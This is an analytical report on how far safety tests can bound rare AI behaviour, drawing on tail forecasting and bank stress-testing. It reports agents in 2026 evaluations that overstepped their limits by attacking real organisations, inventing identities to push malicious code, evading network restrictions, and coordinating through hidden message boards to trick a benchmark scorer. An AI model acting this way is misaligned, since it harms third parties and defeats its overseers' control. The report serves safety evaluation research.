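Analysts need a series of scores to detect a trend break. For a behaviour that nobody has yet seen, they have only a record of runs in which it did not occur. That record limits how common the behaviour can be, and the limit is easy to calculate.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that testers cannot exclude is the one at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

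(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this bound in 1983, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to tests of AI models.

| Clean runs | Highest rate not excluded | Events that rate allows in a million uses | Chance of missing a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
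|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5% |

A developer who sees no instance of an event in 1,000 test runs can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 instances in a million uses. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the developer will probably see none in testing, but a million uses will produce about 100.

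Testers who accept less confidence need fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify automated control systems, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, at 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. But *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sample with no failures gives a lower bound of zero, so testers can't tell a rare behaviour from one that never happens.

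Kaur also measures how strongly a clean record supports a lower rate of harm, by comparing how likely that record is under two rates. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites finds them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

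Skilled attackers can learn more from each attempt. If a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at the 0.1% rate. Kaur chose those figures for illustration, and a real red team would have to know both of its own rates. A team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often learns nothing about a model's safety from a failed campaign, even if its success rate is high.

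### When a thousand runs are not a thousand trials

The bound assumes that each run is an independent draw from the situations that matter. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 20 prompts with 50 attempts at each. If a prompt either always triggers the behaviour or never does, 49 of every 50 attempts add no information. The developer effectively has only 20 trials, and the upper bound is about 14% rather than 0.3%.

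Readers often cannot make this correction from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that developers have reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. For one figure, Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. In one report, Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these numbers can be used directly as n in the formula. A 0% reported without the number of trials is worse, because it may be a small positive rate rounded down.

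Repeating a prompt is still useful for measuring how consistently a model responds to it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority verdict from 20 answers to the same prompt. The verdict from a single answer differed from the majority verdict on about 7.5% of prompts. A model may refuse a prompt once and comply with it later, so it is better to describe each prompt by a probability than by a pass or a fail.

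Test runs are also not independent if the model recognises the test. A model that follows the same cautious policy whenever it detects signs of a test may behave well a thousand times for the same reason, so the later runs add little evidence to the first. Agents that can reach a shared system may also influence one another, which mattered a great deal in July 2026.

### Extending the tail of a distribution

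A developer who can't run millions of tests might try to estimate the rare cases from the less rare ones. Hydrologists face the same problem when they need to estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from 50 years of river records. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of the quantity measured, and a similar result holds for extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values approach one of three families of curve, including the Gumbel. On a Gumbel tail, each tenfold increase in rarity raises the value by about the same amount. For example, if a river passes 4.0 metres once in 10 years and 4.6 metres once in 100 years, it should pass about 5.2 metres once in 1,000 years.

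Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this idea to language models. They begin with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that query shows the behaviour in question. A request that a model nearly always refuses may have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and this number contains much more information than the refusal itself. The forecast then takes four steps:

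1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set of perhaps 1,000.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 into a scale without limits.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000 would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

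If the line is straight, −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
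|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen only refusals, but the trend among the worst queries points to some failures to refuse as the number of queries grows.

A bad answer can be likely across many queries even when it is very unlikely on each one. The chance of at least one bad answer among n independent queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance of a bad answer to query i. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

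### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For most of this work, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. This takes little computation but misses other answers that are just as harmful.

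When the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method was usually close but sometimes very far off. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

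The researchers also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling each query at least 100 times and checking whether the answers contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that set up a model for a particular job and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in practice.

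These experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. A popular model handles billions of queries a day, six orders of magnitude more than a test set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to that scale, and it may, but nobody can check the forecast in advance. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which queries were in the test set.

Later researchers have tried to measure the tail with less extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model, samples from it, and corrects for how much more likely the unsafe version was than the original to produce each answer. The method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query from 500 samples, whereas plain sampling would need about 30,000 runs without an unsafe answer to rule out such a rate.

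In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour, search for similar prompts that produce even more extreme behaviour, and repeat. If three successive stages each keep the top 10%, and 20% of the last group shows the behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long answers, and also tested the ten openly available models for answers that repeat themselves.

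Neither study repeats the 2025 forecasts, so neither shows whether such forecasts would be as accurate for current models. Quoting a single failure rate also calls for caution, because Eshra and colleagues' estimates for the same model varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. They say that their probabilities are controlled measures for comparison, not estimates of how often something happens in real use.

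### Why a tail cannot reveal a new kind of event

From fifty years of records of rain floods, we can estimate how high a river may rise after exceptional rain, but not how high the wave would be if a dam burst upstream, because none of the recorded floods came from a burst dam.

Jones and colleagues' method has the same limit. It assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it as its capabilities grow. Suppose one real query in 10,000 is of a different and far more dangerous kind. A test set of 1,000 will contain none of them about 90% of the time. When that happens, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the fitted line describes only the ordinary tail.

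Evaluators also have to identify a behaviour before they can measure its elicitation probability. Statisticians can estimate how many kinds of failure remain unseen, but those estimates also assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. If the distribution changes, a more precise estimate of the old one's tail does not protect against failures under the new one.

### When finite tests can justify a claim

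*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks, and finds that this depends on whether the claim is about average performance or every case.

For average performance, testers need a list of the settings in which people will use the model, such as hospitals, schools and courts. If the settings have nothing in common, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of settings. If they overlap, testers can use one shared pool of questions and weight each result by how common that question is in each setting. The number of tests then grows roughly as

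(1 + V) × log(m ÷ δ) ÷ ε²

Here m is the number of settings, ε is the error the testers will accept, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and V measures how poorly the best shared pool covers its worst-covered setting. Going from 100 settings to 200 doubles the work if nothing overlaps, but adds about 9% with a good shared pool and a δ of 5%.

Claims about every case are much harder to support. Suppose a task has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion, and a model fails on one unbroken block of 275,000 of them. A tester who doesn't know where the block is and tries a million inputs has at most about a 25% chance of finding it. Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is correct until an input falls inside the block. The failures have almost no effect on the model's average score, but they matter if an attacker is looking for them.

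Knowing how a model works can justify concluding from a finite test that it has no rare failures. If we knew that any wrong rule the model might have learned would give wrong answers on half of all inputs, 20 random questions would miss such a rule only about once in a million times. Nobody has this kind of knowledge about what determines whether a frontier model deceives someone.

Wu and colleagues assume that the tester knows the full family of tasks. Their favourable result therefore justifies using a modest number of tests across many known settings, but it does not extend to a setting that nobody listed.

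### The incidents of July 2026

In two incidents that month, AI agents took harmful actions outside their assigned task during a cybersecurity evaluation. These incidents allow a rough check of which surprises more testing would have revealed.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI attributes one of the 10 runs to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Claude Mythos 5.

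| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

On these figures, Mythos 5's behaviour was not rare. At a rate of 21%, a test of 20 runs would miss it less than 1% of the time. The other five models never showed the behaviour, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, since 44 clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to about 7% even if all five models have the same rate.

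However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left. AISI says that most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained line of activity. If every later case followed from the first, Mythos 5 would have had only one independent event in 43 runs, and a 20-run test would miss an event that rare about 62% of the time. The true figure is probably between 62% and the estimate that assumes independent runs.

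More runs would have helped only under similar conditions. Without internet access, even a million runs could have failed to show an agent contacting a real person. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as was standard in its cyber tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by legitimate means, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

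The evaluation's score would not have revealed the problem either, because it measured whether agents could solve the challenge. AISI's security team found the problem when it noticed unusual network traffic. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It did not anticipate how severe the behaviour would be. Earlier models may have done some of the same things unnoticed, and AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar cases.

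The Hugging Face break-in was much larger. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible, and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the record, so its counts are approximate.

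Agents had already shown the first signs of this in May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents with blocked training tasks tried to get around network restrictions, left notes for one another and eventually reached the internet. In late June, staff investigated an alert and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing two days later. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

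OpenAI had already seen the behaviour in this part of the incident, so it did not need a larger sample to find it. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating or why that mattered. One of METR's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack surprised her. Outsiders had more reason to be surprised than OpenAI did, because they had not seen the events of May.

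Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. An agent without a message board would have had nothing to join. The probability of taking part was therefore not a property of any single agent, and nobody could have estimated it by testing agents one at a time, however many runs they did.

Deploying many agents also makes it more likely that at least one will take a rare first step that others follow. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board. The chance of including such an agent is about 1% in a test of 100 agents and about 86% in a launch of 20,000. If most other agents then join, a behaviour that looked negligible per agent spreads to most of the launch. The 3/n bound doesn't account for this because it assumes that runs are independent.

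The July agents may also have differed from the May agents in a way that no tail estimate would capture. OpenAI says the internal research model behind most of the attack had trained during the period when agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet. If that training taught the model to look for other agents, the process that produced the behaviour had changed, which would make this a regime change. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to answer several questions after such incidents, including whether the behaviour emerged suddenly.

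## How stress-test scenarios are designed

Stress-test designers can invent kinds of events that have never happened, which a sample of past runs can't include. A bank supervisor can ask what would happen if house prices halved, and an AI developer can ask what it would do if its next model were a year ahead of the trend. Designers seldom use this freedom fully, because they need other people to believe their scenarios, and people judge what is believable mostly by what has happened before.

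Bank supervision has the longest record of stress tests. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) divides a stress test into four parts: the exposures under stress, the scenario, a model that calculates the consequences, and a measure of the outcome. If the exposures are a country's bank loans, the scenario might be a deep recession. The model, a set of equations, then estimates how many borrowers default, and the measure of the outcome is the capital the banks have left.

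### Four sources of scenarios

Designers can replay a historical episode, such as the 1987 stock market crash or the financial turbulence of autumn 1998. A replay is easy to defend because nobody can call it impossible, but it leaves out everything that has not happened yet, including crises involving products too new to have been through one.

Scenario designers can also scale up historical shocks. For a test of the British financial system, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used shocks of about three standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average. The resulting scenario can be worse than any event on record, but it only enlarges movements that the records already contain.

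Borio and colleagues show that a stress test can underestimate losses even when its assumptions are harsh. Asset-backed securities are bonds that pay out from a pool of loans, such as mortgages. Before 2007 banks had little data on them, so they often assumed that these securities would default as often as company bonds with the same credit rating. The researchers reconstructed a harsh version of such a test, starting in February 2007. They used the highest default rates ever recorded for company bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression. For bonds that did not default, they assumed a price fall three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. Actual prices still fell further than the test predicted in every rating category except the safest. Scaling up the old figures could not fix the underlying problem, which was that they described a different product. AISI made a similar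 assumption when it gave new models the open internet access it had judged acceptable for earlier ones.

Experts can instead invent a scenario. In principle this frees them from relying on past events, but Borio and colleagues observe that experts usually judge plausibility by historical experience anyway. Even choosing the right risk does not guarantee a useful test. Typical scenarios before the 2008 crisis included severe falls in property prices, which then occurred, but the tests had still given reassuring results.

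Finally, designers can generate scenarios from a statistical model. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) stretches observed samples into more extreme ones. The largest risk factor in each sample grows by the full stretch and the smaller ones by less. If one factor is 99, another is 9, and the stretch is 4, the first quadruples to 396 while the second doubles to 18. This preserves the combinations of shocks most likely to cause large losses, which multiplying every factor by the same amount might distort. On two simulated financial networks, the method reproduced the pattern of severe losses even where rival methods generated no severe cases.

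Deo's method is more useful than replaying past events because it goes beyond the observed range. But it defines a plausible scenario by the extremes of the existing distribution, so, like the tail forecasts for language models, it misses events with a different kind of cause. For example, extrapolating from records of rain floods gives a very large rain flood, but not a flood from a burst dam.

### Severe but plausible

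Supervisors ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible". Borio and colleagues explain that a scenario should be severe enough to be meaningful and plausible enough for people to take it seriously. These aims conflict because the worst scenario anyone can think of is usually among the least likely.

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, turn the phrase into a calculation. They measure how far a scenario lies from normal conditions, set a limit on that distance, and search everything within the limit for the worst loss. Their measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

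distance(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here r is the list of values in the scenario, μ is the list of their averages, and Cov is the covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. With a single factor, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several factors, a combination that follows the usual correlations counts as closer to normal than one that goes against them. The search is for the scenario with the lowest expected profit among those whose distance is at most k.

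Breuer and colleagues compared this search with a hand-picked scenario. Their example is a bank that has lent the equivalent of €1 million in Swiss francs to borrowers in the euro area and expects a profit of about €16,000. The hand-picked scenario, a 3% fall in national output, is 5.42 standard deviations from normal but hardly changes the expected profit. Among scenarios at the same distance, the search found one with an expected loss of about €98,000, more than the capital the rules would require the bank to hold against these loans. The danger was in the exchange rate, because if the franc rises sharply, borrowers owe more in euros and many cannot pay.

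The choice of k can change which danger the search finds, as well as how bad it is. For a similar loan portfolio with safer borrowers, the worst case at k = 4 is a weaker franc, and the bank still expects to earn about €13,900. At k = 6, the worst case is a much stronger franc and an expected loss of about €135,000, so a supervisor who stopped at 4 would have warned the bank about a movement in the wrong direction.

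The method improves on picking scenarios by hand because it looks for the weaknesses of a particular institution and can find combinations that have never occurred. Its averages and covariance matrix come from historical data, so Breuer and colleagues' claim that it overcomes the bias towards history is only partly true.

### How calm data rule out a jump

Before August 2007, the gap between the rate at which banks lent to one another for three months and a nearly risk-free rate stayed between 10 and 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). During the crisis it rose above 300. Suppose a stress-test designer in early 2007 had treated the calm range as two standard deviations either side of the average. One standard deviation would then be 1.25 basis points, and a scenario limited to six standard deviations would allow a gap of at most 20 basis points. The gap reached during the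 crisis was about 230 standard deviations above the average.

A limit on how far scenarios can be from the historical average can also exclude a capability jump. Suppose the best AI score has risen by an average of 10 points a year for nine years, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A limit of 3 standard deviations allows for gains of up to 16 points in a year. A one-off gain of 30 points would be 10 standard deviations from the average, so the search would exclude it.

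If the 30-point gain then happens and the designer recalculates, the average of the ten yearly gains is now 12 points and the standard deviation is about 6.3. The 30-point gain is only 2.9 standard deviations from the average, so it falls within the limit. A bigger jump would also fall within it, because no number in a set of ten can be more than three standard deviations from the set's average. Whether a jump falls within the limit therefore depends heavily on whether the data already contain one, and the limit excludes a first jump just when a warning would be most useful.

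A designer could raise the limit to 10 in advance, but data from calm periods provides no basis for choosing 10 over 5 or 20. With many factors, a limit that high would also allow combinations that nobody finds plausible.

Correlations make things worse when a jump affects only one ability. For two abilities measured in standard deviations from their averages, x and y, with a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

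distance² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If gains in general coding and cyberattack skill had a correlation of 0.8 in past models, a gain of three standard deviations in both would have a Mahalanobis distance of 3.2. The same gain in cyberattack skill alone would have a distance of 5.0. A stress test that limits scenarios to a distance of 4 would therefore include the broad gain and exclude the narrow one. Claude Mythos Preview's gain may have been of the narrow kind, since its clearest lead was in exploit development.

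A regime change can also alter the correlations themselves. *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests* (2025) notes that the Mahalanobis distance applies when two distributions have different averages but the same covariance. The paper considers the opposite case, where the averages stay the same but the covariance changes, and measures how far the new covariance matrix is from the old one. Designers can use this to test whether familiar relationships might break down. But plausibility still depends on how close the new correlations are to the old ones, so a large enough break would again look implausible.

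### What the tests before 2008 missed

On 19 August 2008, the IMF reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, and the country's banking crisis began within weeks. Borio and colleagues know of no system-wide stress test before the global financial crisis that identified the weaknesses building up. They conclude that the tests gave policymakers a false sense of security.

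A method's worst failure may be an unfair test of it, so Alfaro and Drehmann, in *Macro stress tests and crises*, examined 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974. For each crisis, they built a simple model of national output using only data from before it. Their scenario applied the worst downward surprise in that country's past data a year before the crisis began. They then compared the fall in growth in the scenario with the actual fall. In this report's terms, this is a backtest of scaled-up history.

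| Group of crises | Number | Share in which the actual fall was worse than the test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| 2007 and 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of high growth | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of low growth | 14 | 36% |

The tests did worst after good years. When growth had averaged more than 2% a year, five out of six crises were worse than any scenario the designer would have tried. When the economy was already weak, the scenarios were usually severe enough. A tester who wants early warning needs tests that do best after good years, because a weak economy is already a warning.

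More severe scenarios would have solved only part of the problem. In 28 of the 43 cases, the statistical relationships in the model broke down around the time of the crisis, so even a severe enough shock would have been run through equations that no longer applied. The models also assumed that a weakening economy brings down banks, but only just over half of the crises followed weak economic conditions. Borio and colleagues argue that the models got financial instability backwards, because an unstable system is one that an ordinary shock can bring down, while in the models of the time only an enormous shock did much damage. Similarly, on a task that needs 30 correct steps, an ordinary gain in an AI system's reliability can turn rare successes into frequent ones, so a set of scenarios with only spectacular jumps would miss this route to harm.

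Alfaro and Drehmann's model tracked only output and did not account for the damage failing banks do to the economy or for government rescues. They also studied only countries that had a crisis, so their figures show how often a historical scenario was too mild, but not how often a harsher one would have raised alarm over a sound banking system.

A longer history can show that a crisis is less unusual than it looks in recent data. Research shows that the British crisis looks extreme beside the previous ten years but not beside records of output that go back to 1857. But an economy changes a great deal in 150 years, so the older data describe a different system. AI testers can't use a longer history, since METR's series of time horizons goes back only to 2019.

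According to both papers, stress tests are still useful. Borio and colleagues think they work much better once a crisis has begun, because by then the weak points are visible and people are willing to take bad scenarios seriously. That advantage is of little help to someone preparing for a first capability jump.

### What current AI scenarios include

Current scenario sets for AI vary a good deal in how close they come to including a sudden capability gain.

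The most systematic set of AI tests among these examples doesn't include a sudden capability jump. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues started from behaviour that researchers had documented, such as deception, sabotage and attempts to avoid oversight. They sorted it into five kinds of motive, three kinds of dangerous capability and five ways to evade monitoring. Each of their 20 scenarios combines one item from each group and has 20 versions, which makes 400 test cases.

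The suite has 400 cases but only 20 situations, because the 20 versions of each scenario differ only in surface details. The categories allow 75 combinations (5 × 3 × 5), and 20 scenarios can cover at most 27% of them. Some of the missing combinations may not be worth testing, but there is no reason to think that a new model would fail only in the combinations the suite covers.

Huang and colleagues show that grounding tests in known behaviour can be productive. They used cheaper, separate tests of motive, capability and evasion to give each of 13 models a risk score, then compared the score with how often the model failed in the scenarios. The correlation was 0.84. However, all 13 were existing models, so the study did not test whether the score would still work for a model far more capable than any of them. Because the score multiplies the three factors, a jump in capability would raise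 it in proportion, provided that the capability tests still had headroom.

The Bank of England's scenarios are about the financial system rather than the AI models. The deputy governor described them in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter of 1 April to the committee of MPs that had called for AI stress tests. According to the letter, the Bank's scenario analysis covers a range of "plausible" economic and market outcomes from investment in AI and its adoption. A joint group of authorities and firms had also published two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology, and the Bank was working to add AI to its cyber tests. The letter recognises that the future path of AI capabilities is uncertain and that risks could grow rapidly as firms adopt more advanced systems, but it does not mention a scenario in which capabilities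 suddenly improve.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview later that month. In July the Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), wrote to the same committee that progress in some areas had exceeded experts' expectations. He said frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as severe but plausible, because attacks are likely to become faster, more complex and easier to carry out on a large scale. The Bank now expected to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through shared technology suppliers.

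By then the Bank had also drawn up three indicative scenarios for cyber risk. According to Bailey, they depend on how fast firms fix their weaknesses, how the technology improves, and how soon malicious actors get access to it. He warned firms not to assume that the risk would stay where it was, but he doesn't say in the letter whether any of the scenarios includes another sudden gain. The change between April and July resembles the recalculation after a 30-point gain, because in both cases an event seemed more plausible once something like it had happened. But the Bank responded within three months and prepared for more than a repeat of the same event.

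Poudyal's test of university rules comes closer to including a jump, because its three steps raise the AI's capability within the same activity. In one series, AI first helps a student draft an assignment, then produces the assignment for the student, and finally completes a whole semester's work on its own. In another, it helps a student follow a lecture, then attends in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal. The breakpoint is the first step at which the university's documents fail. Because the activity stays the same, a failure at the second or third step is probably due to the AI's new role rather than a change of subject.

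This design covers the size of a capability gain but not its speed. Poudyal examined each step separately against a fixed set of documents, so the results show where the rules stop applying but not how long a university would have to rewrite them. Most committees could manage a rise from the first step to the third over ten years, but the same rise between two annual policy reviews would leave students and staff with no usable rules in the meantime.

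AI developers run their own exercises, but little about them is public. An Axios report of 9 October, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The cause might be a group of agents that escapes from a test or a person who finds an unexpected use for an existing model.

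A capability jump is not among the reported scenarios, but it could be behind either cause. The exercises begin after the damage, so participants don't have to agree beforehand that a particular jump is plausible. Reverse stress tests also begin with a failure, but then search for possible causes. The companies' planning, according to Axios, focuses mainly on what happens next, especially educating members of Congress. OpenAI told Axios that its preparedness exercises cover a range of scenarios that it does not consider inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. One news report isn't enough to establish whether the companies rehearse sudden gains in private, though they may well do so.

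### Evidence and speculation

Poudyal argues that basing scenarios on evidence limits "speculative drift". He drew on 27 sources and scored each scenario on eight criteria, including the evidence for it and how soon it might happen. A scenario needed at least 12 points out of 16, and every one he kept scored 15 or 16. Because he screened the scenarios himself, the scores show that he followed his procedure but don't establish that the scenarios will prove realistic.

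Without such discipline, a scenario writer has no natural place to stop, and a university could spend years preparing for machines that never exist. Breuer and colleagues also ask whether a bank should act on an alarming result from a scenario that hardly anyone believes. If it usually doesn't, staff will learn to ignore the tests. Similarly, Borio and colleagues argue that before the crisis, nobody would have taken seriously a test in which the gap in lending rates reached 300 basis points. Even a designer who had thought of such a test would have had to persuade the bank.

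But the same example also counts against limiting scenarios to what past evidence supports. Everyone judged what was plausible from the calm years, and they were wrong by a factor of about 20. In Alfaro and Drehmann's backtest, scenarios based on the worst surprise in the data were too mild in two-thirds of crises, which suggests that the example was not just one unlucky case. Requiring evidence for each scenario excludes many baseless ones, but also the first event of any new kind.

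For capability jumps, the conflict is less severe than it looks, because a scenario can be well supported even if part of it is speculative. There is good evidence that jumps happen. AI Impacts found large ones in the history of several technologies, and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. But nobody has evidence to support a detailed account of an ability that no model has yet shown. A designer can therefore assume that the next model will be a year ahead in an ability that testers already measure, and ask whether the institution could respond in time. The size of the gain would be a judgement, but the rest of the scenario could meet Poudyal's standard. In his test, this would mean adding a case in which a university has one semester to move from the first step to the third.

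This would not help with a wholly new ability. For that, Alfaro and Drehmann suggest looking at fast-growing new products and at activities that have become very profitable, since doing so could have revealed some of the weaknesses behind past crises. They admit that this is only a starting point and that scenario design also takes creative thinking. By the summer of 2026, one fast-growing activity in AI was running large numbers of agents at once. A designer who had started there might have asked what tens of thousands of agents would do if they found a way to communicate. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May would have been enough evidence to include that scenario.

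## How scenarios are weighted

A designer who adds a scenario about thousands of communicating agents must also decide how much weight to give it relative to a scenario in which nothing unusual happens. If that weight is close to zero, adding the scenario barely changes the result.

Suppose a company considers four scenarios for the coming year and gives each a probability and a loss, in arbitrary units:

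| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 70% | 1 | 0.70 |
| Progress slows | 15% | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Progress speeds up steadily | 13% | 5 | 0.65 |
| Sudden jump | 2% | 100 | 2.00 |

The last column adds up to an expected loss of about 3.4. The jump accounts for 58% of that, although the company thinks it only 2% likely. If the company dropped the jump and rescaled the other probabilities to total 100%, the expected loss would fall to about 1.5. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same worry from a workshop of 22 experts, that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk because any scenario they leave out adds nothing to the total.

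The answer also depends heavily on a number that nobody knows well. If the other three scenarios keep their proportions, the expected loss changes with the jump's probability as follows:

| Probability of the jump | Expected loss | Share from the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9 | 26% |
| 2% | 3.4 | 58% |
| 5% | 6.4 | 78% |

The loss of 100 is as much a guess as the probability, and doubling either has the same effect on the jump's contribution.

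### Four ways to choose

The company wants these figures in order to decide something. Say it can carry on as before, rehearse a response plan at a cost of 1, or install heavy safeguards at a cost of 20. The plan cuts the loss from a jump to 40 and the loss from steadily faster progress to 3. The heavy safeguards cut them to 10 and 1. With the costs included, the company faces these losses:

| | Carry on | Response plan | Heavy safeguards |
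|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Progress slows | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20.5 |
| Progress speeds up steadily | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| Sudden jump | 100 | 41 | 30 |
| **Probability times harm** | 3.4 | **3.0** | 21.1 |
| **Equal weights** | 26.6 | **12.1** | 23.1 |
| **Worst case only** | 100 | 41 | **30** |
| **Largest regret** | 70 | **11** | 20 |

Multiplying probability by harm narrowly favours the plan. Equal weights favour it too. They treat the jump as 25% likely, though they look neutral because nobody has to defend a probability. They also depend on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. If she split "the trend continues" into three versions, the jump's weight would fall from a quarter to a sixth.

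A company that looks only at the worst case would choose the heavy safeguards, even though it would then lose about 20 units in years when nothing much happens. This rule has no natural limit, since someone can always imagine a worse case. Breuer and colleagues add a limit by searching for the worst scenario within a plausibility bound.

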